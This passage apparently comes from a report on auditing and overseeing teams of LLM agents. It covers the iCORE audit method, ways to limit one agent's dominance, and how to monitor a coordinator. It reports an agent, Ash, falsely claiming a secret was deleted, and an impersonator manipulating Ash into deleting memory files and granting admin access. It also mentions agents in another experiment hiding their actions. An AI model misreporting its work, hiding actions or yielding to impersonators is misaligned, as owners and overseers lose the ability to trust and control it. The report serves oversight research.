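*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed method. Its system, iCORE, keeps one graph of what the agents did and produced, and another of the remaining work and who is responsible for it. A map connects the two graphs so that a reviewer can trace each claim about the work to an action and to evidence.

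Suppose an agent marks the payment page as tested. The auditor looks for a valid test report and checks which agent produced it. Without a valid report, the page does not count as tested. iCORE also checks whether another available agent would be clearly better suited to the job, which in the experiments meant an estimated value more than 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent doing the work had an estimated value of 0.70 and another available agent had 0.80, iCORE would flag the assignment.

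Zhang and colleagues tested this on teams of three agents doing structured tasks, many with deliberate faults. One version of iCORE only kept the full record. The other also told agents what was wrong and checked their repairs. The scores below measure how much of the required work was correct at the end, from 0 to 1:

| Setup | Controlled simulation | Real language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best alternative with a partial record or none | 0.671 | 0.495 |
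| Full record only | 0.638 | 0.356 |
| Full record with feedback and checked repairs | 0.789 | 0.667 |

Teams that had only the full record did worse than the best of the simpler setups. The paper's headline gains of 15 and 31 percentage points come from comparing the two versions of iCORE. The gains over the best alternative are about 12 and 17 points.

The tests with real models used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model that chose from a fixed set of options. The agents also shared one goal. It is not yet known how well iCORE would work with agents like those in Anthropic's experiment, which had conflicting goals and hid some of their actions.

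The audit should not rely on an agent's own report, which is poor evidence. After an agent named Ash wiped its email setup, it claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox, which an auditor should have checked.

An audit of this kind would not necessarily reveal an unappointed leader. If the tester persuades the team to use a poor database, every later task may still be well documented and go to a suitable agent. A reviewer could use the record to help trace where the idea came from and who adopted it, but would still need to rerun the project without the tester's suggestion to see whether the team would have chosen that database anyway.

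### Ways to limit one agent's influence

Designers have several ways to keep one agent from dominating a group, and the evidence for some of them is thin:

| Option | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models | Fewer shared mistakes, but different models still share many | More models to test, and a larger one may dominate |
| Neutral names | Barkett's stronger model deferred about half as often when it had a senior title | Agents can't see who has relevant expertise |
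| Varying the speaking order | Reid and colleagues recommend it, but cite no test of it | Unsuitable when one task depends on another |
| Rotating coordinators | Guo and colleagues' teams worked somewhat faster with regular elections than with a fixed leader | More messages, and the same agent may keep its influence |
| Independent first answers | They preserve each agent's answer before others can affect it | An extra call per agent, and agents may still follow the majority later |
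| Logs of who influenced whom | Zhang and colleagues' teams improved when they received feedback based on the record, but not from the record alone | Storage, review time and reruns to confirm influence |

When a question has a right answer, the best place to start is with the answers agents give before they see each other's. These are easy to collect, and a reviewer can compare them with the final answers to see who moved towards whom. Qu and colleagues found that agents often give up correct answers when their peers agree on a wrong one, so a program could keep the first answers and send cases with a large shift to a person. The method helps less with open-ended work such as writing a migration plan, where Dochkina's agents did better when they read each other's finished sections.

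Mixing models needs more care, because it can create the kind of leader that designers want to avoid. It also does less to prevent shared errors than it may seem to. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random mistakes on a question with four options would match only a third of the time. The error also spread among the agents that searched for o3's contact list, even though they came from different companies.

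Neutral names make sense when titles are unrelated to ability, but otherwise they remove information that could be useful. Agents may not use that information well. Pappu and colleagues' teams failed to match their expert's ranking even when they knew who the expert was. A designer could describe an agent's ability without giving it a rank, for example by writing "scored 90% on database tasks" instead of "senior architect". Neutral names don't have to make the log harder to read, as long as every agent has its own permanent ID.

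Rotating the coordinator role changes the formal hierarchy but may not change who has influence. If every coordinator asks the same agent for advice, the group still has a single leader, but that leader is harder to identify. Anyone who rotates coordinators should therefore also test whose proposals the group adopts under each one.

### When a visible leader helps

Most of these measures are meant to spread influence more evenly. There is also a case for concentrating it in one agent that everyone can see.

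Ten agents that can all message each other form 45 pairs. If every message has to pass through one of them, a coordinator, only nine pairs communicate directly, and one person has a better chance of following what happens. Hammond and colleagues suggest concentrating monitoring on the most critical parts of a network. A company can test the coordinator's model more thoroughly than the others and pause the whole group by pausing one agent. It also helps if the same agent stays coordinator, because a reviewer who knows how it usually behaves is more likely to notice a change.

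Having a reviewer watch the coordinator works only if the coordinator actually leads. Telling a swarm that one agent was its CEO made little difference to the games in Anthropic's experiment, so a title alone does not make an agent the leader. If replacing the tester's model changes the main decisions more than replacing the coordinator's does, the reviewer should watch the tester.

A strong leader also makes its own quality more important. Faulkner and colleagues' groups, for example, usually collapsed under a fixed competitive leader.

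The leader is also an obvious target for anyone who wants to control the group. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed the agent Ash for more than an hour to leave its Discord server, and Ash kept promising to go. When its owner wrote that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately decided to stay, rightly deferring to the owner's authority. But another researcher impersonated the owner by changing their display name. Ash had caught this trick in the original channel by checking the account's permanent ID, but in a new private channel it accepted the name as proof. The impostor then got Ash to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. If Ash had been coordinating other agents, the impostor could have given orders to all of them.

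A coordinator needs a reliable way to recognise its owner, and it should not be able to approve its own most serious actions. Reid and colleagues point out that human organisations already prevent anyone from both starting and approving an important action. However, a cautious reviewer can keep a team from making progress, as in Yang and colleagues' mathematics teams. It makes sense to require a person's approval for releasing software or deleting data, but to let the agents choose variable names themselves.
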